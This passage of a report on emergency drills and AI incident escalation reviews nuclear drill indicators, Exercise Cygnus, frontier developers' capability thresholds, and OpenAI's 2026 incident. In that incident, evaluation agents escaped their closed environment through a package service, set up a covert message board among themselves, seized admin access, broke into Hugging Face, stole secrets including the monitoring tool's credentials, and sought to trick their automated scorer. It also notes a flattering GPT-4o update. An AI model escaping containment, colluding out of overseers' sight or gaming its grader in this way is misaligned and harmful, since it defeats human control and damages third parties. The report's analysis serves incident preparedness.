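NRC staff chose the 90% threshold by looking at inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997. They assumed that each exercise contained ten decisions and that players had succeeded wherever inspectors reported no problem. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 decisions, a success rate of 96%. The staff then took the square root of the success rate, called the result, 9.7%, a standard deviation, and subtracted it from the success rate to get about 87%. They rounded this up to 90%.

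The NRC acknowledges that this calculation may not be rigorous, and it is wrong. For a plant with 120 decisions and a 96% chance of getting each one right, the standard deviation is about 1.7 percentage points. An average plant would therefore almost never fall below 90% by bad luck, but a plant that made mistakes twice as often would still score at least 90% about nine times in ten. Experts from the NRC, the states and the industry considered 90% a high standard, and it may be a reasonable minimum, but it is poor at detecting a moderate decline.

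A plant can also raise its score by holding more drills. Suppose staff get 88 of 100 decisions right, then hold extra drills and get 48 of 50 right. Their score rises from 88% to 90.7% (136 of 150). The NRC considered limiting how many decisions could count, but decided against it because it wanted struggling plants to practice more. Having no limit gives plants more reason to practice, but it makes the indicator a worse measurement because the score partly reflects how many drills a plant holds.

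The NRC also worried that a plant could send the same few people to every exercise and coach them through "dress rehearsals". A second indicator therefore tracks the share of people in key emergency roles who take part in drills, and the NRC increases its oversight if that share falls below 80%. An AI developer that tests only its best incident team would have the same problem, since someone else may be on call when a real alert comes.

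### A decade without a failing score

NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that from 2015 to 2024, the only indicators that fell below the top band concerned disturbances in a plant's operation, so no US plant's score on the drill indicator fell below 90%.

NRC staff cited the lack of significant problems as a reason to inspect drills every two years instead of every year. Under a procedure that took effect in July 2026, inspectors based at a plant spend five to seven hours every two years checking three drills or other preparedness activities (NRC, 2026). This is part of a reduction of about 38% in routine inspection hours, which the NRC justified by the industry's strong performance. The same month, the NRC proposed letting all types of reactor use performance-based emergency planning (NRC, 2026), so drill results may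 matter more while inspectors watch fewer drills.

The high scores could mean that staff are skilled or that the test has become too easy. The scores cover many decisions by many people, and they count real emergencies as well as drills, which is one reason to think the staff are skilled. The NRC's first test of the indicator, on data from 70 plants, is weak evidence that the scores reflect skill. The low scorers were mostly plants whose emergency preparedness the NRC already thought was getting worse, but those scores came from inspection reports, and the NRC's opinion of the plants probably did too.

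NRC (2012) acknowledged that plant staff and local officials had become so used to the scenarios that exercises needed more uncertainty. After an exercise in Iowa in which a truck ran into a nuclear plant and eventually caused a radioactive release, NRC official Bob Jickling told The Gazette that he did not want responders to assume every exercise would end with damaged fuel and a release. Responders who assume this can prepare for the next step before instrument readings justify it.

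NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) required nuclear plants to hold more varied exercises, including simulated attacks on the plant (the commissioners' votes list this among the rule's improvements; NRC, 2011). Some exercises now had to end without a harmful release. Sentinel Colorado reported that people questioned this change more than any other because it built a reassuring assumption into the planning. An exercise without a release does give local officials less practice at protecting the public, but exercises that always end in a release cannot show whether staff would escalate too far in a milder event.

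The NRC still checks for repetition. Under NRC's *Exercise Evaluation–Scenario Review* (2026), inspectors compare each scenario with those of the previous two years and note whether the plant is repeating whole scenarios. Under NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), the agency may ask for another exercise if players have recently practiced much of the same scenario. Inspectors also look for organizers who prompt players toward the right answer, and they don't accept one success by a well-drilled team as proof that a plant has fixed a problem.

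Inspectors keep their observations secret until plant staff have finished reviewing the exercise, then compare the two lists of mistakes. This tests whether the staff can recognize their own errors, which they will have to do when no inspector is present. An AI developer could copy the method by asking an outside observer to grade a drill separately.

The scores are therefore good evidence that plant staff can quickly apply a written scheme to the events it describes. They are weaker evidence of how well staff would classify unfamiliar events. Like agreement among CVSS raters, they can't show whether the scheme assigns the right class.

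### Whether practice improves performance

Many studies have examined whether drills work, but most are weak. A 2017 scoping review of health emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues mapped the existing studies without combining their results, so it gives no overall effect size. Participants generally said they had gained knowledge and confidence, and organizers found gaps in their plans. But most studies relied on what participants reported just before and after an exercise, and few had a comparison group or followed people into a real emergency.

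A drill may make people more confident without making them better at judging severity, and they may then spend less time checking. In a later study of the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, Skryabina and other colleagues found that health workers who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared for the response. This finding at least comes from a real emergency, but workers who take part in exercises may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

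In 2025, Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues published a trial of phishing drills with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months, they sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. They randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of several kinds of training that appeared immediately after a mistake. Employees in the training groups failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

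The trainees may have learned little because they hardly looked at the material. About three quarters spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it immediately. People who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later, but completion was not random, and careful people were probably more likely to finish. Employees who had recently completed the hospital's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

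The choice of email affected click rates much more than training did. Fewer than 2% of people clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. If an organization used the vacation email in January and the password email in June, its click rate would fall by about 29 points even if nobody had learned anything. Scores from incident drills have the same weakness. A team that improves from 70% to 90% may have become better at judging severity or may just have had easier scenarios.

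The trial does not show that all drills are useless. Checking an email takes a few seconds in the middle of other work, while a team classifying an incident has minutes to consult a procedure and colleagues. But the trial is a good reason to measure the effect of drills instead of assuming it. A developer could randomly choose half its on-call engineers for a drill this month, test everyone on the same new scenarios next month, and then train the rest.

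### Exercise Cygnus and its successor

A drill can also reveal a weakness that nobody then fixes. In October 2016, more than 950 people from British ministries, local authorities, the health service and other bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus. They responded to a simulated influenza pandemic that could infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The organizers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Their 22 detailed lessons included the need for more social care capacity and better ways to manage a large number of deaths.

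The government acted on some of the exercise's recommendations. Officials drafted emergency legislation that later became the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But much of the work stopped when the government moved staff to planning for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. The COVID-19 Inquiry heard that officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations when the pandemic arrived. The government did not publish the report on the exercise until October 2020, so outsiders had little chance to ask about the other 14.

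Cygnus was also a poor test of whether officials would recognize a pandemic and respond early. It began in the seventh week of the outbreak, when the virus was already widespread, which suited Britain's plan for influenza. Players had to manage the consequences, not decide whether a few strange cases justified an emergency. A smaller exercise that February, Alice, had simulated an outbreak of MERS in England. Its participants asked officials to compare quarantine with self-isolation for patients' contacts, a question much closer to the one Britain faced in early 2020.

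In its 2024 report, the COVID-19 Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also recommended that the government publish the findings within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. These deadlines do more than another exercise alone would to address the failure to follow up on Exercise Cygnus.

Exercise Pegasus followed in the autumn of 2025. It simulated an enterovirus outbreak instead of influenza, with separate days for the virus's emergence, its containment and the later effort to limit the harm. Officials therefore had to make early decisions with little information, which they had not had to do in Cygnus. AI developers can use this difference when designing their own drills. A drill that opens with "an agent has stolen customer data" tests the response team, but one that opens with a list of puzzling connection requests also tests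 whether anyone would call that team.

### Exercises for AI incidents

AI organizations have much less practice. In December 2025, the nonprofit The Future Society convened 36 experts from governments, companies and research groups in London to discuss serious AI incidents. Its summary of the meeting, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, reports that AI organizations' capacity to respond often "exists on paper only". Staff may have had no training or may have forgotten it, and new model capabilities can make a procedure obsolete before anyone uses it. The experts contrasted this with aviation and nuclear power, where exercises are mandatory and routine. These points gained support in discussion, but they are not measurements of how prepared companies are.

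Specialists seem to consider better preparation cost-effective. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and other fields to rank possible improvements to AI security. Frameworks and playbooks for incident response ranked third for cost-effectiveness, although they were not among the ten most important priorities. However, a playbook is only a written plan, and Cygnus showed how much can be wrong with written plans that look adequate.

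The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two exercises in 2024, with around 150 specialists from government agencies, AI developers and other companies. In the second, they responded to a simulated attack on an AI system in the financial sector. CISA used the results to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on what companies and agencies should tell one another during an incident. The exercises dealt more with cooperation between organizations than with how each should grade an alert.

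Research groups have run more speculative games. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs a game in which about a dozen players act as government leaders, heads of AI companies and the AI systems themselves as AI starts to automate AI research. In 2025, the research institute RAND described a game called "Robot Insurgency", in which players acted as senior US national security officials during a wave of cyberattacks. The players could not tell at first whether a foreign government, terrorists or AI agents acting on their own were responsible. Much of their response depended on who was behind the attacks, so RAND emphasized the need for better ways to attribute them.

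None of these organizers published scores for how accurately players judged severity. Scoring an open-ended game would be difficult because the players' choices change the story, and nobody can say what the correct severity rating would have been. Such games are useful for finding options and disagreements that a written plan leaves out, but a company can't use them to learn whether its staff escalate too much or too little. AI developers have promised exercises in their safety policies but have rarely published the scenarios or results.

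### What 27 correct answers out of 30 can show

A developer could score severity judgments without a large exercise. Suppose it writes 30 short scenarios, each with the logs and messages an on-call engineer would see, and a team rates 27 correctly. The team's score of 90% matches the NRC's threshold, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 73% to 98%. With 270 correct answers out of 300, the interval would narrow to between 86% and 93%.

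The total also doesn't show which mistakes the team made. Suppose 15 scenarios are serious and 15 are decoys (harmless events that look alarming), and two teams each get 27 right.

| Team | Serious events escalated | Decoys left alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| B | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

Team A under-escalates and Team B over-escalates. At the earlier figures of $20 million per missed incident and $200,000 per needless pause, Team A's three errors would cost $60 million and Team B's $600,000. Team B looks far better only because half the events in the drill are serious. If 1 event in 10,000 is serious in real life and Team B escalates a fifth of the harmless ones, it will order about 2,000 needless pauses for every real incident, costing $400 million.

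The decoys may be harder than ordinary alerts, so Team B's real false alarm rate is probably lower than 20%. Team A's perfect record on 15 decoys is weak evidence, because by the rule of three its false alarm rate could be as high as 20%, the same as Team B's rate on the decoys.

Decoys are the only kind of case that an organization with no incident history has in abundance. It can take old alerts that turned out to be harmless, remove the explanations, and ask engineers to grade them again. If a team escalates none of 300 such alerts, the upper bound on its false alarm rate falls to 1%. The organization should first check that the original explanations were right, because reusing an alert that staff wrongly dismissed would teach the team to dismiss the next one.

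The developer will learn more if players also write down the probability that each event is serious before discussing it. If a team gives ten scenarios a 20% chance and five of them are serious, it is underestimating the danger, even if its escalation decisions happened to be right. The Brier score summarizes such forecasts as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a serious event and 0 for a harmless one. Lower scores are better. Giving a serious event a 90% chance scores 0.01, while giving it 20% scores 0.64. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

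These probabilities need adjusting before anyone applies them to real alerts. Suppose players know that half the scenarios are serious, and one player gives an event an 80% chance of being serious, which implies a likelihood ratio of 4. With a real base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same evidence would imply a chance of only about 0.04%, too low to justify even the one-hour cut in network access, which was worthwhile above 0.05%. Evidence would have to make her 99% sure in the drill to come close to justifying a full pause in real life. Without this adjustment, a drill full of serious events could train people to escalate far too often.

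Ambiguous cases have no single correct answer, so they need a different kind of score. The developer can ask several outside experts to grade them in advance, as Haustein and colleagues did with invented outbreaks, and then check whether the team's probabilities fall within the experts' range. It can also write two versions of a scenario that differ in one important fact, such as whether the address the agent contacted belongs to an empty test machine or a server full of customer records. A team that gives both versions the same grade either missed the difference or used a scale that doesn't capture it.

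People who know they are in a drill will look harder for trouble than an engineer on an ordinary night shift. To measure ordinary vigilance, the developer can occasionally send an invented alert through the real monitoring system without warning the person on call, as airports test screeners with fake weapons. A supervisor has to know about the test and be able to stop the response before anyone shuts down a product or calls a government. The developer should also tell staff that such tests happen and that they must treat every alert as real. If engineers start to assume that the strangest alerts are tests, the drills will cause them to miss real incidents.

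Serious scenarios are still the hardest to write, since the developer has had no serious incidents of its own to copy. METR's 44 cases and other companies' incidents are a better starting point than invention, because they include misleading details that a scenario writer might not think of. Someone outside the response team should choose and adapt them, because people who write both the escalation rules and the scenarios will tend to test the dangers their rules already cover.

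## Escalation rules written by AI developers before an incident

AI developers have mostly written escalation rules for dangers they can test for in advance. They had no catastrophes to learn from, so they tied their strongest responses to capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do in tests, whether or not it has done any harm. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of those policies set capability thresholds. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

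AI developers can write escalation rules without a base rate of past incidents by working out which steps stop most people from making weapons today and testing whether an AI model helps with them. Nuclear analysts also start by mapping the steps that lead to an accident, but they then estimate a probability for each one. AI developers generally have not done this in their published policies.

### From a test result to a safeguard

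The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are the easiest to compare. The table draws on the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
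| Warning | No fixed score; staff weigh all the evidence | A test score chosen in advance | An alert threshold below the critical level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Executives, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Response | Filters on dangerous requests, vetted access, protection against theft of the model | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development | Security at a recommended level, and a written case that release is safe |

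OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model. If the model scores above the chosen threshold, specialists study it more closely, and staff send a report on its abilities to the Safety Advisory Group. The group recommends whether to treat the model as "High", the level in the table, which requires safeguards before release. A higher level, "Critical", covers abilities that could create a new kind of threat and requires safeguards during development as well.

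Google DeepMind sets its alert threshold below the dangerous level because a model could otherwise cross that level between rounds of tests. When a model sets off the alert, the company studies the model further and plans a response.

Anthropic also used to specify its tests in advance. In October 2024 it began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, partly because fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger an alarm too early. Under this rule, an ambiguous result counts against the model.

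### Two precautionary activations in 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the biology threshold, which it had been able to do for every earlier model, but it had not determined that the model had crossed it.

Part of the evidence came from an experiment in which non-experts wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon and specialists graded them. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, and writing a good plan is much easier than producing a working weapon. Anthropic released both models on the same day but applied the stricter safeguards only to Opus 4.

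The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that block requests and answers involving dangerous biology. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. In research that Anthropic published that January, an early version added about 24% to the cost of running a model and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Engineers then had a reason to reduce the cost, and a year later the company reported a version that added about 1%.

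OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and run code to complete tasks. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June, as its models approached the threshold, the company had described the safeguards it was strengthening, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). With the agent, it introduced constant monitoring for dangerous biology and penalties for accounts that sought it. The monitors could also block questions from legitimate biologists.

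Later evidence did not settle whether either model was dangerous. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. But the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and too few people in either group finished for the trial to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but that those tests did not show the risk was high either.

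Both activations were still reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a $100 billion catastrophe. The rule in the section on thresholds justifies them if the chance of the catastrophe is above about 1 in 2,000. A developer that "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability will often think the chance is higher than that. The companies could also loosen the safeguards later, but could not undo an attack.

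Outsiders cannot check this calculation against the companies' own figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the policies of twelve companies and found that none stated its tolerance for risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state how likely such harm would have to be before the company considered it unacceptable.

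### Plans for when something goes wrong

An incident response plan, by contrast, takes effect only after something has gone wrong. China's emergency framework has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the developers' policies closely match the first two.

The policies are weaker on the response phase. Stelling and colleagues scored each policy on 65 criteria, and the median company got 18% overall. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to develop or release a model. Five companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, scored 10% or less for escalation procedures. Anthropic, xAI and the Emirati company G42 each scored 50% for their incident protocols. xAI's steps were more detailed but all optional. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, because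 it promised regular safety drills.

These scores measure what companies have written, and a company may have better procedures than it publishes. NVIDIA's score likewise reflects a promise and does not measure how well its staff perform in drills. Anthropic earned its 50% with an earlier policy, in which it promised to develop procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access to models. The governance commitments in its July 2026 policy do not include that promise. Anthropic may keep such procedures in other documents, since it describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety.

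The policies also differ in whether they name the people who can stop a model. An engineer who finds an alarming log at night needs a name and a phone number. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and G42 has a board of four named positions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory body, but executives can decide without it. Google DeepMind's earlier policy named three internal councils, which the company replaced with the vaguer phrase "appropriate governance function". In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

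The Future of Life Institute also asks companies about their emergency plans. In an earlier survey, OpenAI said it had formal plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff, but did not say what the thresholds were. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave more detail, reporting a plan with a threshold for declaring an emergency, a named incident commander and a 24-hour roster. It also said it had held at least one live drill in the past year and could return every user to an older model within 12 hours. Yet Z.ai has published no safety framework, and the institute's 2026 index gave it a D−. If Z.ai's answers are accurate, a company can prepare for emergencies without publishing capability thresholds. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 index completed that year's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

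OpenAI told the institute that it had used its ability to withdraw a model at least once. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the formal tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 and later called the decision to release it wrong. The update had not crossed any capability threshold, and no rule required anyone to act on the testers' impression, which was the best early warning.

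The gap is wider for the most serious events. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that developers have not agreed on how to escalate risks, and that there is no clear threshold for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response.

### Anthropic gives up its unilateral pause

Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of danger and adequate safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

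Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, it will keep its ASL-3 protections or better, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and set nonbinding public safety goals. It promises to delay a model only if the model can automate AI research and one of two conditions holds. Either Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, in which case it has to match them. It may still choose to pause at other times.

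The company argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Under the threshold rule, a pause that prevents less of the loss requires a higher chance of catastrophe to justify it. Suppose a pause costs $5 billion. If it would prevent a $100 billion catastrophe, it is worthwhile when the chance of that catastrophe is above about 5%. If competitors would continue and the pause would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 50%. The argument is sound, but it depends on the company's own estimate of what competitors will do, and a company that loses money by pausing has a motive to assume they will continue.

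Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. A strict pause rule works badly when the measurement is this subjective, because a small change in someone's judgment could determine whether the company pauses.

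Critics think the change damaged trust in all such promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The Future of Life Institute counts OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons publicly. They contrast this with unexplained changes at other companies, such as xAI, which replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so.

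Anthropic said in its new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the original promise was never tested and nobody can know whether the company would have paused. A commitment that a company can withdraw before it becomes difficult to keep is weak evidence of what the company will do in an emergency, although the public record of the withdrawal at least lets outsiders adjust their expectations.

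### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

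OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. As of August 18, a significant number of tasks were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

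The firm rating came on September 1. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on the new test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Specialists also watched Astra break into a well-defended browser and operating system.

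OpenAI had therefore acted on an uncertain result more than three weeks before it had enough evidence for a firm one. This is how a precautionary threshold should work. The model was not yet on sale, so safeguards could still make a difference.

It is less clear how much of that summer's pause the threshold caused. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI says that pause came after the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. It held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on August 28, once new security requirements were in place. The break-in and the Astra finding came too close together to tell what OpenAI would have done after the finding alone.

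OpenAI also judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It expected them to interrupt some harmless work, including tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while tasks running through the company's API would stop. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce false alarms.

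### What a capability rating leaves open

Capability thresholds are useful to an organization with no incidents because they give it something to measure and give its engineers a deadline. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready when it needed them because it had described them well before any model required them.

These escalation rules depend on tests that find what a model can do. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, though it thought the risk was low. A capable model might also behave differently when tested. Tests also exist only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and Stelling and colleagues gave nine of twelve companies a score of zero for commitments to look for unknown risks.

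Companies can also change their own thresholds. Google DeepMind once gave doubling the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, then replaced the number with a phrase about "historical rates". Anthropic changed its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and says the threshold has been hard to apply. Some revision is reasonable, because a first threshold will often be wrong. Outsiders should be most suspicious when a company relaxes a threshold just as its models approach it. Laws in California and the European Union now give some of these policies legal weight, which makes unannounced revisions riskier for the company.

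The most important limitation is that a model's rating does not measure how serious an incident is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical. A more capable model can also behave more safely. In tests based on that break-in, with safeguards turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while the more capable Astra never did.

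The rating is still useful background for an engineer who sees an agent scanning the internal network, because it helps the engineer estimate how much damage the agent could do if the scan is what it looks like. A developer could build this into its severity scale by starting an unexplained scan at SEV-3 for a weak model and at SEV-1 for a model with a Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI's monitoring rules for Astra partly do this, because they cover a larger share of its activity than they do for weaker models and require staff to pause anything they cannot quickly explain.

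## OpenAI's response to its agents' break-ins, May to July 2026

OpenAI reacted much more slowly to agents that were already misbehaving than it did a few weeks later to Astra, which it restricted as a precaution. Its staff saw signs in May and June 2026 that agents were leaving their closed environments. OpenAI did not stop the agents until late July, after they had broken into Hugging Face and taken control of parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, dates most of its decisions, so outsiders can compare what staff saw with what they did.

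The agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on a closed environment to contain them. The agents could still reach Artifactory, a shared service that supplied them with software packages, and most of the harmful activity went through it. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and which did most of the damage.

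### Two warnings before the outage

The first warning signs came from training runs. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. It tried to reach them through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file behind. Four days later, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a different file it lacked. More agents found the notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

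By May 26, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told or what it decided. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as letting the work continue. OpenAI began training the persistent model on June 11, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The new model could read what earlier agents had written, so the message board was still open then.

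On June 27, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep (a scan for ways into other machines) inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognized that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and they kept it for nine days.

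### A fast repair and a fast restart

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline. Responders who investigated the next day found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with other signs of a takeover. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. On July 6, OpenAI told Artifactory's developer, JFrog, about the flaw the agents had used. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

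OpenAI responded quickly and competently to a broken service. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI had therefore repaired the flaw without deciding whether it was safe to run the same kind of agents again.

The agents reached the internet again early on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and had a new message board that evening. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick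 it into passing them on tasks they could not solve.

OpenAI made no decision about the attack while it was happening because its staff did not know about it. The report records no alert that reached them between the restart and July 19. In June, staff had failed to escalate an alert they had seen. This time they did not see the attack at all, so a better severity scale would not have helped.

### Hugging Face's weekend

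The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday, July 11. By the time they lost access on Monday, they had run commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, including the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 7,677 of these actions took place on Saturday and 3,892 on Sunday, together about two thirds of the total.

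Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them in time, and the alerts did not receive the higher severity they deserved, according to noze's summary. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that automatic defenses blocked numerous attempts over several days without anyone reacting. It is usually sensible to ignore one blocked attempt, because the defense has worked, but a long series shows that somebody is still trying. Staff who read each block as a success would be making the same mistake as people who are reassured by a near miss.

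Hugging Face eventually caught the intrusion with a language model that sorts security signals and looks for connections between them. The company cut off the agents' access on July 13, and their last recorded action came about 58 hours after they first obtained confidential data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and begun replacing credentials as a precaution, including some that the attackers were not known to have taken. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

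The company also improved its alerting so that a high-severity signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This should shorten the delay once a signal is graded high, but it does less for the problem noze describes, in which the individual signals never received a high grade. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that staff had to correlate thousands of weak signals across several systems, with the successful attacks "hidden inside the noise" of failed ones. A rule like the one for European banks, which combines small incidents with a shared cause, would help if a program applied it every few minutes instead of monthly.

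Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with other companies' commercial AI models, but their safeguards wrongly blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. A company that depends on a commercial model for incident response should test it on realistic attack logs during a drill and have a replacement ready.

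### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attackers had taken its data. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19 (just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based), the company's monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first.

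Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's own cloud storage. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. One agent solved its assigned task in the intended way three minutes before the shutdown began.

On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own records. The date of that discovery is not public, so it is unclear whether the companies could have made the connection on July 17.

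OpenAI widened its response as it learned more. On July 20, it blocked ExploitGym entirely, removed Artifactory from the research environment and initially denied outside network access to all work there. It publicly disclosed the incident on July 21, although no law clearly required it to. By July 23, it had reportedly shut down all work using the persistent model's family, and on July 25 it stopped training and running that model and any models derived from it. On July 29, staff found one more version still running, which suggests that OpenAI had no complete list of where its models were in use.

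### Why staff let the agents continue

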